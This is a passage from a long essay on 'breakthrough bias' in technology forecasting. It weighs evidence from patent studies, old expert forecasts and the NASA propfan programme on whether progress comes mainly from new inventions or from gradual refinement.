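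Standard Oil of New Jersey developed the Tube and Tank cracking process, and later led the group that developed Fluid cracking to get round Houdry's patents. Fluid cracking used a new working principle, but where it replaced Tube and Tank in the company's own refineries, it would count in the growth accounts as an established firm improving its own product. The accounts can also record creative destruction where there is no new technology, as when a new Walmart store takes customers from local shops. Service and retail firms make up most of the jobs data.

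NBER's *Does Creative Destruction Really Drive Economic Growth?* supports the narrower claim that growth does not mainly come from new firms. It can look like direct evidence for incremental technology because it describes established firms' improvements to their own products as "refinements".

Patents give more direct evidence about the technology. Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the wording of American patents going back to 1840. They classed a patent as a breakthrough if it differed from earlier patents but resembled many later ones. These breakthroughs came in waves, with electricity and transport prominent in the 1880s and computers and communications after 1980. Productivity tended to grow faster after a wave.

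The faster growth may come largely from the long run of further work that these inventions started, so this is weaker evidence for breakthroughs than it first appears. A patent qualifies for the index only if many later inventors work along similar lines, which excludes inventions that nobody developed further.

### Why a percentage share can mislead

All these estimates try to divide progress between invention and refinement. The division makes sense if each would have contributed the same amount without the other, but often it wouldn't have. Burton's process had to stop every day or so while workers cleaned out the vessel, and however well they learned to run it, it remained a batch process. Continuous cracking removed that limit and gave engineers a new set of things to improve.

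A small example shows how this affects the shares. An old process makes a product for $100, and refinement could lower the cost only to $90. A newly invented process then makes it for $80 at first and for $40 after years of refinement.

| | Before refinement | After refinement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old process | $100 | $90 |
| New process | $80 | $40 |

A historian who follows events in order attributes $20 of the $60 total saving to the invention and $40 to refinement, so refinement gets two-thirds of the credit. The calculation from Enos's figures works this way.

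Without the invention, engineers would have refined the old process instead, and the cost would have ended at $90 rather than $40. The invention therefore lowered the final cost by $50, or 83% of the $60 total saving. If engineers had made the invention but never refined it, the cost would have stayed at $80, so refinement lowered the final cost by $40, or 67% of the total saving. The two percentages add up to 150%.

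The shares credited to invention and refinement add up to more than 100% because invention alone saves $20 and refinement alone saves $10, while both together save $60. The remaining $30 requires both. The historian credits all of it to refinement only because refinement came later. The same problem affects attempts to divide progress in AI between new ideas and accumulated engineering.

A forecaster needs to know how much the technology now in use can still improve. At the $80 stage, a forecaster should expect the cost to halve without another invention, and would make a large error by assuming that the fall depends on one. At the $100 stage, a forecaster who counts on refinement alone will predict $90 and miss most of the fall. Yet both could cite the same history, in which refinement supplied two-thirds of the gain.

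The plant studies are little help in estimating that room. Enos found that improvement of each process almost stopped when a better one arrived, but refiners had little reason to keep improving a process they were about to abandon. His figures therefore cannot show whether the old process had reached its limit or engineers had just stopped working on it. Garcia-Macia and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their accounts, which do not show how the sources of growth affect one another. The threat of a new competitor might discourage an established firm from investing in its product, or push it to improve the product faster.

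## Why forecasters look for inventions

Critics have offered five explanations for breakthrough bias: stories about heroic inventors, the linear model of innovation, the questions researchers ask forecasters, rewards for novelty, and the greater visibility of inventions. Historians have good evidence that most of these exist, but only the wording of questions has come close to being tested for its effect on forecasts.

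### Heroic inventors

A forecaster who believes that James Watt invented the steam engine and Thomas Edison the light bulb may expect the next great advance to depend on another inventor like them.

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the American law professor Mark Lemley (2011) argues that patents, court cases and marketing often decided who got the credit for an invention. Edison improved on an incandescent bulb that William Sawyer and Albon Man had already patented. He found that a bamboo filament worked better than their carbonised paper, and he was better at manufacturing bulbs. Other inventors soon replaced the bamboo. Watt held a broad patent on one version of the steam engine, which many people were trying to improve. In Lemley's account, a different design that rivals developed to avoid Watt's patent made steam engines practical. Alexander Graham Bell applied for his telephone patent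 on the same day that Elisha Gray filed papers for a similar device. Bell did not yet have a working telephone, but he won in the Supreme Court.

Famous people can also get credit for other people's work. In 1895 Francis Jenkins built a film projector that, unlike Edison's machine, held each picture still for an instant. Jenkins's financial backer stole the prototype and sold it to a theatre chain, which marketed it as the "Edison Vitascope".

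Lemley also draws on studies of *multiple discovery*, in which several people independently make the same invention at about the same time. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases. Lemley concludes from this and later surveys that almost all significant new technologies had two or more independent inventors.

A list of 148 duplicates cannot show how common duplication is, because that also requires a count of the inventions that only one person made. In a rebuttal on IPWatchdog (2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson object that Lemley did not establish that the cases in his historical sources were inventions, or that they were simultaneous. Lemley also cites evidence that 90 to 98% of modern patent lawsuits target independent inventors rather than copiers. But a lawsuit needs two parties with overlapping technology, so this figure is weak evidence about inventions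 that had only one inventor. The historical record can also undercount duplicates, because an inventor who hears that a rival has succeeded may give up and leave no trace.

Even if Lemley is right about how common multiple discovery is, it is poor evidence against breakthroughs. Five people who invent the telegraph in the same decade have still introduced a new working principle. What multiple discovery undermines is the belief that an invention depends on one person, and a forecaster who gives up that belief should become more confident that inventions will arrive. If five teams each have an independent 30% chance of success by a certain date, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. (It is lower if all five are waiting for the same missing component.)

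Heroic stories could therefore make a forecaster expect too few inventions. They explain misplaced credit more convincingly, because someone who thinks Edison's first bulb was the finished product will overlook the better filaments that followed. But Lemley's evidence is about inventors and their patents, so it cannot show that such stories affect forecasts in either direction.

### The case for leaps

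Some economists go further than Lemley and treat technological progress as almost automatic. Arthur Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, criticises one such theory, which Roger Koppl, Stuart Kauffman and colleagues set out in 2023. They model new goods as combinations of existing ones:

M(t) = M(t−1) + P·Σ αᵢ·C(M(t−1), i)

Here M is the number of kinds of goods, and C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. αᵢ is the share of those combinations worth trying, and P is the chance that trying one produces a valuable new good. Ten goods can form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, while 100 goods can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. The number of goods therefore grows very slowly for a long time and then extremely fast. Koppl and colleagues conclude that the Industrial Revolution was inevitable.

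Diamond objects that Koppl and colleagues get this result by holding P and αᵢ constant. Laws, funding and the persistence of individual inventors should all affect how many combinations people try and how many of them work. Bad enough institutions could reduce both numbers to zero, preventing the explosion. Koppl and colleagues accept that weak property rights held back innovation in medieval China. Diamond uses the stories of Wilbur Wright, the railway engineer George Stephenson, the physicist Leo Szilard and others to argue that progress is not always incremental or inevitable.

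He also argues that a person who could only extrapolate would have found the Industrial Revolution inconceivable. A graph of economic output also doesn't show what Diamond considers the main benefit of new technology, the effect of goods such as antibiotics and air conditioning on people's lives. A forecaster who extends that graph could therefore predict output correctly and still miss the inventions that mattered most.

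Diamond makes a good case that leaps happen, but we can't tell how often from stories about people who succeeded. It is also very hard to predict when a leap that depends on one person's courage will happen. Forecasters can take his argument as a reason to leave room for large surprises, but not as a way to predict a particular invention. Even if he is right, refinement can still matter a great deal. The Wright brothers flew first, but as Lemley notes, their aeroplane did not work very well, and Glenn Curtiss and others soon built better ones.

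### The linear model

Hargadon attributes breakthrough bias to the linear model. A forecaster who believed in it would look for the technologies of 2050 in today's laboratories and follow each discovery through development to use. The forecast would leave out improvements that factory engineers made without new science, such as a better way to run a machine.

Critics often trace the linear model, in which every innovation begins with basic research, to Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War. His 1945 report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, argued for public funding of science. Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear* (2020) quotes his statement that scientists do basic research "without thought of practical ends", and attributes to him the view that long-term progress nonetheless depends on it. That is a much weaker claim than the linear model,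 and Bush's career and other writings suggest that he expected basic and applied research to contribute to each other. Backhouse and Maas also found competing models of science among his advisers, in the recommendations of one committee where two historians of science and two economists prepared material for the report.

Benoît Godin, in his history of the model, *The Linear Model of Innovation*, found its source hard to identify. Over some fifty years, people who used, improved or criticised the model had rarely cited an original statement of it, and most had taken it for granted. The historian David Edgerton argues in *The ‘Haldane Principle’ and other invented traditions in science policy* that academics invented the linear model in the 1980s to describe how people had thought in the past, and that nobody had proposed it as a guide to policy. In 1991, within about ten years of the model's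 invention if Edgerton's dates are right, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg wrote that "everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead", in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 3873* (2022).

A weaker form of Hargadon's explanation can still hold despite this objection, because a forecaster can look down on refinement without accepting the whole model. Works in Progress quotes an example from the early 1950s, well before Edgerton's date. The second annual report of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the American agency that funds basic research, warned of mere "minor improvements and refinements of obsolete processes and equipment".

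In *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons*, Edgerton (2007) complains that histories of technology still assume the linear model even though no academic would defend it. *Against revolutions* makes a similar argument about the history of science, where stories of sudden revolution persist as "ghost narratives" in teaching and research, even among people who reject them.

The linear model is a plausible cause of breakthrough bias, but there is no direct evidence for this yet, and unstated assumptions are difficult to test. One could compare forecasts by research scientists and production engineers in the same industry. If the explanation is right, the scientists should expect more from discoveries. The existing dispute over the linear model concerns science policy and its history, so settling it would not show what forecasters believe.

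### The question RAND asked

A forecaster may also list inventions because someone asked for them. The best-known example comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In 1963 and 1964 it surveyed experts about the next 50 years using the *Delphi method*, in which people answer a series of questionnaires separately and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes six panels, on science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. RAND approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire.

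Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to list "major inventions and scientific breakthroughs" that its members considered both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. They sensibly wanted to prevent the opposite of breakthrough bias. They told the panel that studies that extrapolate from current technology almost unavoidably leave out discontinuous advances.

The question left little room for gradual improvements. An expert who expected electronic circuits to become 20% cheaper every year for decades had no obvious place to write that down, because it was neither an invention nor a breakthrough. Some gradual changes still made the list of 49 suggestions, including cheaper desalination, reliable weather forecasts and the miniaturisation of electronics.

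In the second questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer turned these gradual changes into events by asking for the probability that each item would be implemented in a given period, such as 1965 to 1968. They told the panel to count a gradual development as implemented once its effect on society was no longer negligible. They used each person's answers to work out the year by which the item had a 50% chance of happening, then reported the median year. Such a date shows when an improvement begins to matter but not how far it goes afterwards, when compounding has most of its effect. Gordon and Helmer later listed asking for specific dates for gradual developments among the faults of their study.

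Gordon and Helmer's own choices also shaped the results. The panel reached a reasonable consensus on 10 of the 49 items, and Gordon and Helmer chose 17 of the other 39 for further questions. The science panel's final chart has 31 items, including gravity control and the breeding of intelligent animals for menial work, but it omits the miniaturisation of electronics.

The population panel, by contrast, estimated birth and death rates up to 2050, and Gordon and Helmer turned the answers into curves. These experts could express gradual change, yet they still expected much slower growth than a simple extrapolation implied. Bauman, in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, points out that they expected about 8 billion people by 2100, when the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020. Experts can therefore underestimate a steady trend even when asked for quantities. But the two panels had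 different members and subjects, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the type of question.

A better clue comes from an item that Gordon and Helmer reworded over three rounds. They first asked when personality-control drugs would come into popular use, and the median answer was 2050. When they specified widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, the median fell to 2000. It fell to 1983 after they reworded the item again, partly to exclude alcohol. The panel's membership had also changed, though, and its members had seen one another's answers and some of the reasons for them. Gordon and Helmer thought that clearer wording had probably narrowed the range of answers, but were less sure that it explained the change in the median.

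This comes closest to testing any of the five explanations, but it concerns the wording of one item, not the choice between asking about breakthroughs and asking about trends. A proper test would randomly assign experts to one question or the other. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) uses Gordon and Helmer's question to illustrate how to frame a forecast. The same chapter warns that subtle changes in the wording of opinion polls may substantially change the results.

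The 1964 list is weak evidence that experts neglect refinement, because nobody asked the science panel about it. The list could still mislead readers who have not looked at the questionnaire. If they took it as a general picture of the future, they would conclude that the experts expected almost all progress to come from breakthroughs.

### Rewards for novelty

The NSF had a reason to disparage refinement, because it had to persuade Congress to fund basic research. Companies that want US patents have to present their work as a departure from what came before, because the law excludes improvements that would be obvious to ordinary specialists. Founders seeking investors and journalists seeking stories have similar reasons to prefer a new kind of battery to a factory that wastes slightly less material. Edgerton suspects academics of the same habit. He thinks universities have played only a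 marginal part in invention, and that the standard histories exaggerate their role by concentrating on the few technologies to which academic research contributed.

Some incentives work the other way. According to Edgerton, the carmakers Ford and General Motors spent the most on research and development in the years before 2007, although biotechnology, computing and pharmaceutical firms received more attention. A manufacturer that has just built an expensive factory gains from persuading investors that its existing product has a long future. The energy experts who feared ridicule had a reason to forecast moderate change, whether from invention or refinement.

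People can also promote an invention without believing in it. The press kept reporting IBM's hopes for the Josephson computer after most of the company's internal task force had voted to cancel the programme. Rewards for novelty may therefore distort what people announce more than what they privately expect, although an outside forecaster who relies on the announcements will be wrong either way. Researchers could test this by comparing public forecasts with confidential ones by the same people, or with forecasts on which they had bet money. IBM is only one case, and its task force was judging a programme already in trouble.

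### Inventions are easier to see

An invention usually has a name and a date, which makes it easier to remember than many small changes to a factory's temperatures, timings and materials. In the paper mills that Tremblay visited, some improvements never appeared in the accounts as capital spending. A forecaster who tries to remember what drove past progress will therefore think mostly of inventions, and may expect future progress to come from them too. Failed inventions are also easy to forget, which makes new ones look more likely to succeed than they are.

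Edgerton finds a similar imbalance in written history, which he says concentrates on large, conspicuous technologies around the time of their invention. His examples of neglected technology include corrugated iron, asbestos cement and the hosepipe. He argues that Nazi Germany's military power owed more to the horse than to the V-2 rocket, and that its army relied on horses more heavily than Napoleon's armies had. These examples show that historians overlook old and humble technologies, but not quite that they overlook improvements to them, since horses changed little between 1810 and 1940.

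In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called the *availability heuristic*. In one experiment, people heard a list of men's and women's names. The names of one sex were more famous, but the list had slightly more names of the other. Most people thought the sex with the more famous names had more names on the list. Engineers plausibly make the same mistake about famous inventions, but remembering a list of names is a very different task from forecasting the cost of a battery.

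Poor visibility may help explain why trend models were more accurate than experts in the comparison by Meng and colleagues. It cannot explain the whole error, because the models also underestimated progress.

Refinement is easier to see once someone plots it. Moore's law summarizes thousands of separate changes in chip making in a single line on a graph, and the National Research Council uses it as an example of forecasting by extending a trend. If the difficulty of seeing refinement is an important cause of breakthrough bias, forecasters should underrate refinement less in industries that have a well-known curve like this than in others.

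## What scored forecasts show

If a well-known curve makes refinement easier to foresee, old forecasts about computing should have been more accurate than those about other technologies. A famous list of forecasts in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Anthony Wiener and the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, allows a rough check. It contains 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

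In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to score the list. They rated a prediction 1 if it was remarkable and had come true, 2 if it was good and had come true, 3 if it might still come true, 4 if it was wrong and 5 if it was baffling. Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. This rule is strict. If seven experts rated a prediction 2 and the eighth rated it 3, it would fail with an average of 2.125, even though seven experts thought it had come true.

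About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were accurate, compared with less than about half in each of the other eight fields. Albright attributes this to steady improvements and cost reductions in the underlying technologies, which forecasters could already see in 1967.

That fits the idea that a visible trend helps forecasters, but Albright proposed this explanation after seeing the scores, and it is based on one field out of nine. Other fields had trends too. The British economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, points out that someone in 1966 who had extrapolated from past progress in materials, transport and pharmacology would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Computing differed because its trend continued, which nobody could be sure of in 1967.

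The 80% hit rate also doesn't show that Kahn and Wiener foresaw how far computers would improve, because their forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" counts as a hit whether computing became a hundred or a million times cheaper.

Luke Muehlhauser accepted Albright's scores and asked how good those scores were in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). He found this hard to judge, partly because many items are vague and nobody in 1967 had asked other experts how likely the same innovations were. It is also unclear how much Kahn and Wiener meant as prediction, since they called their book "a framework for speculation".

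Muehlhauser nevertheless thinks they were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. They also separately listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, five to one in favour, is a probability of 83%, so they must have considered each item on the main list more likely than that. They should then have expected more than 83 hits, but they got about 45.

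This overconfidence is not necessarily breakthrough bias. Kahn and Wiener did not believe in every invention they could imagine, since they listed ten further "radical possibilities" that they did not expect by 2000, or perhaps ever. Their forecasts show breakthrough bias only if their errors fall mainly on inventions.

### Sorting inventions from refinements

One rule classes a forecast as a refinement if the product or service it names was already in ordinary use in 1967 and the forecast was that it would become better, cheaper or more common, and as an invention otherwise. A looser rule also counts a forecast as a refinement if someone had already shown the working principle in practice.

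The table applies both rules to twelve items. Eight are the best-rated and worst-rated forecasts in Albright's study, three are failures that Kay mentions, and the last is a forecast that Albright's judges disagreed strongly about. Ocean mining here means deep-water mining.

| Forecast for 2000 | Outcome | Ordinary-use rule | Working-principle rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Hit | Refinement | Refinement |
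| Cheap, high-capacity communication | Hit | Refinement | Refinement |
| Many applications of lasers | Hit | Refinement | Refinement |
| Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | Hit | Invention | Refinement |
| Nuclear explosives for mining and power | Miss | Invention | Refinement |
| Cheap ground-based missile defence | Miss | Invention | Refinement |
| Ocean mining | Miss | Invention | Refinement |
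| Undersea colonies | Miss | Invention | Refinement |
| Automated grocery and department stores | Miss | Invention | Refinement |
| Human hibernation for hours or days | Miss | Invention | Invention |
| Human hibernation for months or years | Miss | Invention | Invention |
| New techniques for physical fitness or skills | Disputed | Unclear | Unclear |

Under the ordinary-use rule, all three refinements came true but only one of the eight inventions did, which seems to strongly support the critics of breakthrough bias. Under the working-principle rule, four of the nine refinements and neither of the two inventions came true, so refinements account for five of the seven failures. Six inventions count as refinements under the second rule because their principles had already been shown to work by 1967. By then, satellites were relaying television across the Atlantic, American engineers had dug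 a crater with a nuclear explosive, navy divers had lived on the sea floor for weeks, and an automated grocery store had opened in Memphis in 1937.

These success rates can't be generalised to the full list, since most of the twelve items were chosen because they were clear hits or clear misses. They show that the choice of rule can reverse the conclusion. The level of description also matters. Cheap communication is a refinement to a telephone user, but much of the new capacity came from optical fibre, which no telephone company was using in 1967. Not all the misses concern technology. Kay thinks that automated stores were feasible but that people didn't want them.

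In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, George Wise (1976) found that fewer than half of the predictions he examined, all by Americans, had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same did not differ significantly in accuracy from predictions of change. This counts against the idea that forecasters simply expect too much change. But incremental improvement is also change, so Wise's result leaves open whether forecasters expect the wrong kind, such as breakthroughs instead of incremental improvements.

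### Futurists and their trends

The software engineer Dan Luu scored predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He judged the predictions himself and included only those that were specific enough and old enough to check. He counted near misses as misses and left out statements that something "may" happen.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions (7%) right on a list that an admirer had cited as evidence of 86% accuracy. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read. Patrick Dixon, who writes about business trends, did best, with 10%.

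Some of these errors clearly show breakthrough bias. Kaku expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020, replaced by optical, molecular or DNA computers. But Luu blames many of the others on faith in trends. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. According to Luu, the true rate was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Dixon correctly expected telephone lines to become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005.

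Luu and Albright seem to disagree about trends mostly because they discuss different uses of them. Kurzweil assumed that progress would speed up, which is much riskier than extending a measured trend unchanged, the method that Farmer and Lafond tested. Dixon got the price trend roughly right but misjudged what people would do with cheap telephone lines.

Kurzweil's few hits tended to be dull, such as his prediction that cochlear implants would be widely used in 2019. Breakthrough bias might explain this, but so might the fact that dull predictions usually require less change. Luu did not sort the misses into bold and dull ones, so his data can't show whether Kurzweil did worse at predicting inventions than their difficulty would explain.

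The physicist Gerard O'Neill, one of the futurists on Luu's list, described breakthrough bias himself. Around 1980 he wrote that scientists tend to overestimate the chances of major breakthroughs and underestimate "straightforward developments well within the boundaries of existing knowledge". He then predicted that a fleet of 1990s spacecraft could carry several hundred million people a year, and that many space colonies would exist by about 2010. Luu found that none of the O'Neill predictions he could check were correct. O'Neill seems to have regarded mass space travel as one of the straightforward developments that others had underestimated.

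All these percentages depend on how the predictions are scored. In a separate project, volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 on a scale from true to false. Luu notes that 12% of their votes were "true", but only 3 of the 105 predictions had an average rating closest to "true". Holden Karnofsky used the 12% figure and called Kurzweil's record somewhere between mediocre and fine. He reported on his blog, Cold Takes, that a wide search for systematic evidence about futurists had turned up little.

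### Breakthroughs measured by sales

In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017), Jeffrey Funk used sales figures rather than opinions to assess accuracy. He examined the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT Technology Review chose, after talking to experts, in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. He dropped seven as too vague to measure, such as "enviromatics", and looked up the market size of the other 33, mostly for 2015, in summaries of market research reports. Funk made the judgments himself, with a colleague's help on the biological technologies. When a definition was uncertain but usable, he chose the larger market, for example by counting all of "big data" as data mining.

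Only four of the 33 picks had sales above $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen had sales below $100 million. The success rate is 12% with a threshold of $10 billion, 36% with $1 billion and 58% with $100 million. It also depends on when sales are measured. Natural language processing, chosen in 2001, had a market of only $1 billion to $5 billion in Funk's data, which predate the chatbot boom.

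Funk considers the magazine's record much worse than Kahn and Wiener's, because only 10% of its 40 picks succeeded, compared with more than 40% of their forecasts. The comparison is unfair because Albright's judges only had to decide whether an innovation had arrived, while Funk required annual sales of more than $10 billion.

He also lists eight technologies that the magazine missed, including smartphones ($400 billion in sales) and cloud computing ($175 billion). He found them by searching the business press for recent successes. The list shows that the editors overlooked important technologies, but not how unusual that was, since a magazine that picks ten a year will always miss some.

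Funk blames the poor choices largely on the linear model of innovation. Many picks, such as glycomics and metabolomics, sound to him more like research disciplines than products. The big successes, whether or not the magazine picked them, became practical as processors, memory, displays and internet connections steadily improved. He thinks forecasters should watch such components and work out what they will soon make possible.

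This is good evidence that refinement matters, but weaker evidence of breakthrough bias. Funk classes smartphones and the other missed technologies as breakthroughs because they involved large changes in concept and architecture. So the editors picked the wrong breakthrough products, and overlooked refinement only in components. Better components were also not enough for success. Wireless sensor networks could use the same cheap electronics as smartphones, yet their sales were below $1 billion.

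One pick, "universal memory," does closely fit the claim that forecasters favor breakthroughs and underestimate incremental improvement. It was proposed as a replacement for several existing kinds of memory chip, but its sales were below $100 million. Funk notes that the capacity of ordinary flash and DRAM memory chips had been doubling every 18 to 24 months for many years.

### What the lists leave out

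Kahn, Wiener and the magazine's editors, like RAND's science panel, set out to list new things. Their lists can show which expected inventions never arrived, but they leave out most of the refinements that people underrated, so those can't be scored. A low score could also mean that forecasters were too optimistic about every kind of technology, old or new.

Computing makes the lists even harder to interpret. If 20 of Kahn and Wiener's 100 items were in computing and communication, and 80% of those were correct, they would account for 16 of the 45 hits, and the success rate for the other items would be 36%. Funk's successes also depended on electronics and the internet. Refinement may therefore appear to beat invention largely because of progress in silicon chips.

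### A test with pairs

A better study would pair each forecast about a challenger with one about the incumbent, made on the same date, for the same target year and in the same units, preferably by the same person. Researchers could take every suitable forecast from a chosen set of trade journals and years. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Carie Mullins, 2018) set out to verify at least 400 forecasts, which researchers could also search for suitable pairs.

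Some forecasts about incumbent technologies are precise. Open Philanthropy quotes one from 1977 that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. To test for breakthrough bias, a researcher would need an equally precise 1977 forecast about electric cars, and would still have to decide whether "average" in the mileage forecast meant new cars or all cars on the road.

Whether a forecast is right can depend on its target year. In the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), the mathematician Ralph Gomory recalls a time when people expected electronic devices to replace disk drives soon. The heads that read a disk then flew about a micron above its surface, and few people believed they could go lower. Engineers lowered them, and disks survived for decades. The prediction was therefore wrong for 1995 but right for 2020, by which time flash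 memory had replaced disks in most laptops.

Researchers must also specify in advance which market a forecast covers. MIT Technology Review's *Great expectations* describes how gallium arsenide failed to displace silicon in computing, where buyers expected falling prices, but became a key material for high-speed chips in mobile phones.

The score for a pair of forecasts, B, is the incumbent technology's ratio of actual to forecast performance divided by the challenger's. Suppose someone predicted that in ten years disks, the incumbent, would store 10 times as much per dollar and memory chips, the challenger, 100 times as much, and the actual figures were 40 and 50. The incumbent's ratio is 4 and the challenger's is 0.5, so B is 8. Breakthrough bias should push B above one on average, and incumbent bias should push it below one. General optimism cancels out if it inflates both forecasts in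 the same proportion. Researchers should still report the separate ratios, because B alone does not show which forecast was wrong. They could also check whether the forecaster did worse than a simple extrapolation of the incumbent's past trend.

Challengers that never reach the market have no actual performance to compare with the forecast. Dropping them would hide the worst cases of breakthrough bias, so the study also needs a cruder count of how often the technology that forecasters expected to be ahead by the target year was behind. It should count predictions that favoured challengers separately from those that favoured incumbents. Breakthrough bias should make the failure rate higher for predictions that favoured challengers.

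The study would have to be fairly large. If the natural logarithm of B has a standard deviation of 1, individual results will often be off by a factor of nearly three in either direction. An 80% chance of detecting an average bias of 35% (ln 1.35 ≈ 0.3) at the usual 5% significance level would then require about (2.8/0.3)² ≈ 87 independent pairs. Pairs from one industry are not independent, because an unexpected advance or delay in silicon technology, for example, affects every forecast about computers. Testing 87 pairs of computer components would therefore be much weaker evidence than testing 87 pairs spread across medicine, transport, energy and materials.

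## Aircraft engines: the propfan and the improving turbofan

Airliner engines nearly provide such a pair. In the late 1970s NASA funded work on both the incumbent engine, the turbofan, and a challenger, the propfan, and its engineers estimated how much fuel each would save. The propfan flew well but no airline bought one, and turbofans went on improving for decades. The turbofan's improvement explains less of the propfan's failure than it first appears to, so this is not a clear case of breakthrough bias.

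### How a bigger fan saves fuel

A jet engine pushes an aircraft forward by throwing air backwards. In a *turbofan*, a gas turbine called the core burns fuel and turns a large fan. Most of the air from the fan flows around the core instead of through it. The *bypass ratio* is the mass of air that goes around the core divided by the mass that goes through it.

An engine can produce the same thrust by pushing a little air hard or a lot of air gently, and the gentle push wastes less energy. Suppose an engine takes in a mass m of air each second at flight speed V and throws it out at jet speed J. The thrust is m(J − V), and the useful power is the thrust times V. The power spent on speeding up the air is ½m(J² − V²). Dividing useful power by power spent gives the *propulsive efficiency*:

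2/(1 + J/V)

If the jet leaves the engine at twice the flight speed, propulsive efficiency is 67%. At 1.5 times the flight speed it is 80%, and the engine needs about 17% less energy to do the same work. These ratios are realistic for the period. In *Advanced Subsonic Transport Propulsion*, Nored, Ciepluch and colleagues (1981) put the peak propulsive efficiency of turbofans of the time at around 65% and estimated that a propfan would be about 20% more efficient at Mach 0.8.

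Slowing the jet without losing thrust takes a larger fan. In a turbofan the fan sits inside a duct, so a larger fan needs a larger casing, and at some point the extra weight and drag waste more fuel than the slower jet saves. Removing the duct allows a much larger fan with less drag, as Noon (2026) explains in *Open Fan Engine Technology Aims for Epic Efficiency*. Ordinary propellers have no duct either, but those of the 1950s rapidly lost efficiency above Mach 0.6. The propfan's designers gave it thin, swept-back blades to keep a propeller's efficiency at close to the speed of a jet aircraft.

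### Three projects and a figure of 35%

The oil embargo of 1973 and the price rises that followed pushed fuel from a quarter of American airlines' direct operating costs to more than half. Congress turned to NASA, which began a fuel-saving programme in 1976. Bowles and Dawson, in *The Advanced Turboprop Project*, describe the programme's three engine projects. One redesigned parts of existing turbofans and aimed to save 5% of fuel within a few years. The Energy Efficient Engine project aimed for 10 to 15% from an entirely new turbofan. The Advanced Turboprop Project, which developed the propfan, aimed for 20 to 30%.

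By 1981, Nored and colleagues expected the Energy Efficient Engine to use 14 to 15% less fuel than the large turbofans of the 1970s. They thought the propfan could save about 35%, but it was the furthest from being ready.

Much of that 35% came from the engine's advanced core rather than the propfan's blades. Nored and colleagues explained that if a new turbofan saved 15% compared with a conventional one, a propfan with an equally advanced core could save 30 to 35%. The propfan's advantage over the new turbofan would then be between 1 − 0.70/0.85 and 1 − 0.65/0.85, or 18 to 24%. NASA's engineers had therefore accounted for improvements in turbofans in 1981, but people who repeated only the 35% figure left them out.

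Estimated fuel savings were even larger when the baseline was an older engine. According to *NASA/industry advanced turboprop technology program*, replacing the turbofans on the older narrow-body fleet with propfans could cut fuel use by up to 50%. That comparison is useful to an airline with old aircraft, but it is little help in predicting whether a propfan would beat the next turbofan.

In 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, wrote in a draft report that much of the saving attributed to the turboprop would not materialise. NASA's managers objected strongly. In the final version, the auditors wrote only that the use of turboprops on airliners in 1995 was "still uncertain" but had gained support. A researcher who scored only the published forecast would miss the draft, which was more pessimistic and more accurate.

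### The GE36 and Boeing's 2,500 days

In 1983 the engine maker General Electric (GE) surprised NASA with a propfan of its own, the GE36 or Unducted Fan. Its two rows of propeller blades, at the back, spun in opposite directions, which reduced the energy wasted swirling the air. Propellers have to turn much more slowly than turbines normally do, so engineers usually put a gearbox between them. GE disliked gearboxes because they were heavy and costly to maintain. Smithsonian magazine's *The Short, Happy Life of the Prop-fan* describes how GE's engineers interlaced two sets of turbine blades that also spun in opposite directions. This doubled the speed of each set relative to the other, so a fairly small turbine could drive the propellers directly.

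Ground tests in 1985 showed a fuel saving of 20%, according to Bowles and Dawson. The GE36 first flew on 20 August 1986, on a Boeing 727. By the following February it had made 25 flights and reached Mach 0.84 and 39,000 feet, according to the magazine Airways. A second series of tests, on a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, added 93 flights. NASA's propfan, which had a gearbox and a single row of blades, flew on a Gulfstream business jet in 1987. Bowles and Dawson write that its flights confirmed the predicted saving of 20 to 30%.

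Boeing had already proposed an aircraft designed around the GE36, a 150-seat airliner called the 7J7. At the 1985 Paris Air Show it handed out 7J7 brochures with the slogan "2,500 Days", which meant delivery by about the spring of 1992. Boeing intended the 7J7 to burn half as much fuel as the Airbus A320, a turbofan airliner of similar size that had not yet flown. This was far more than the engine alone could save, and part of the gain was to come from a lighter composite structure.

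| Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
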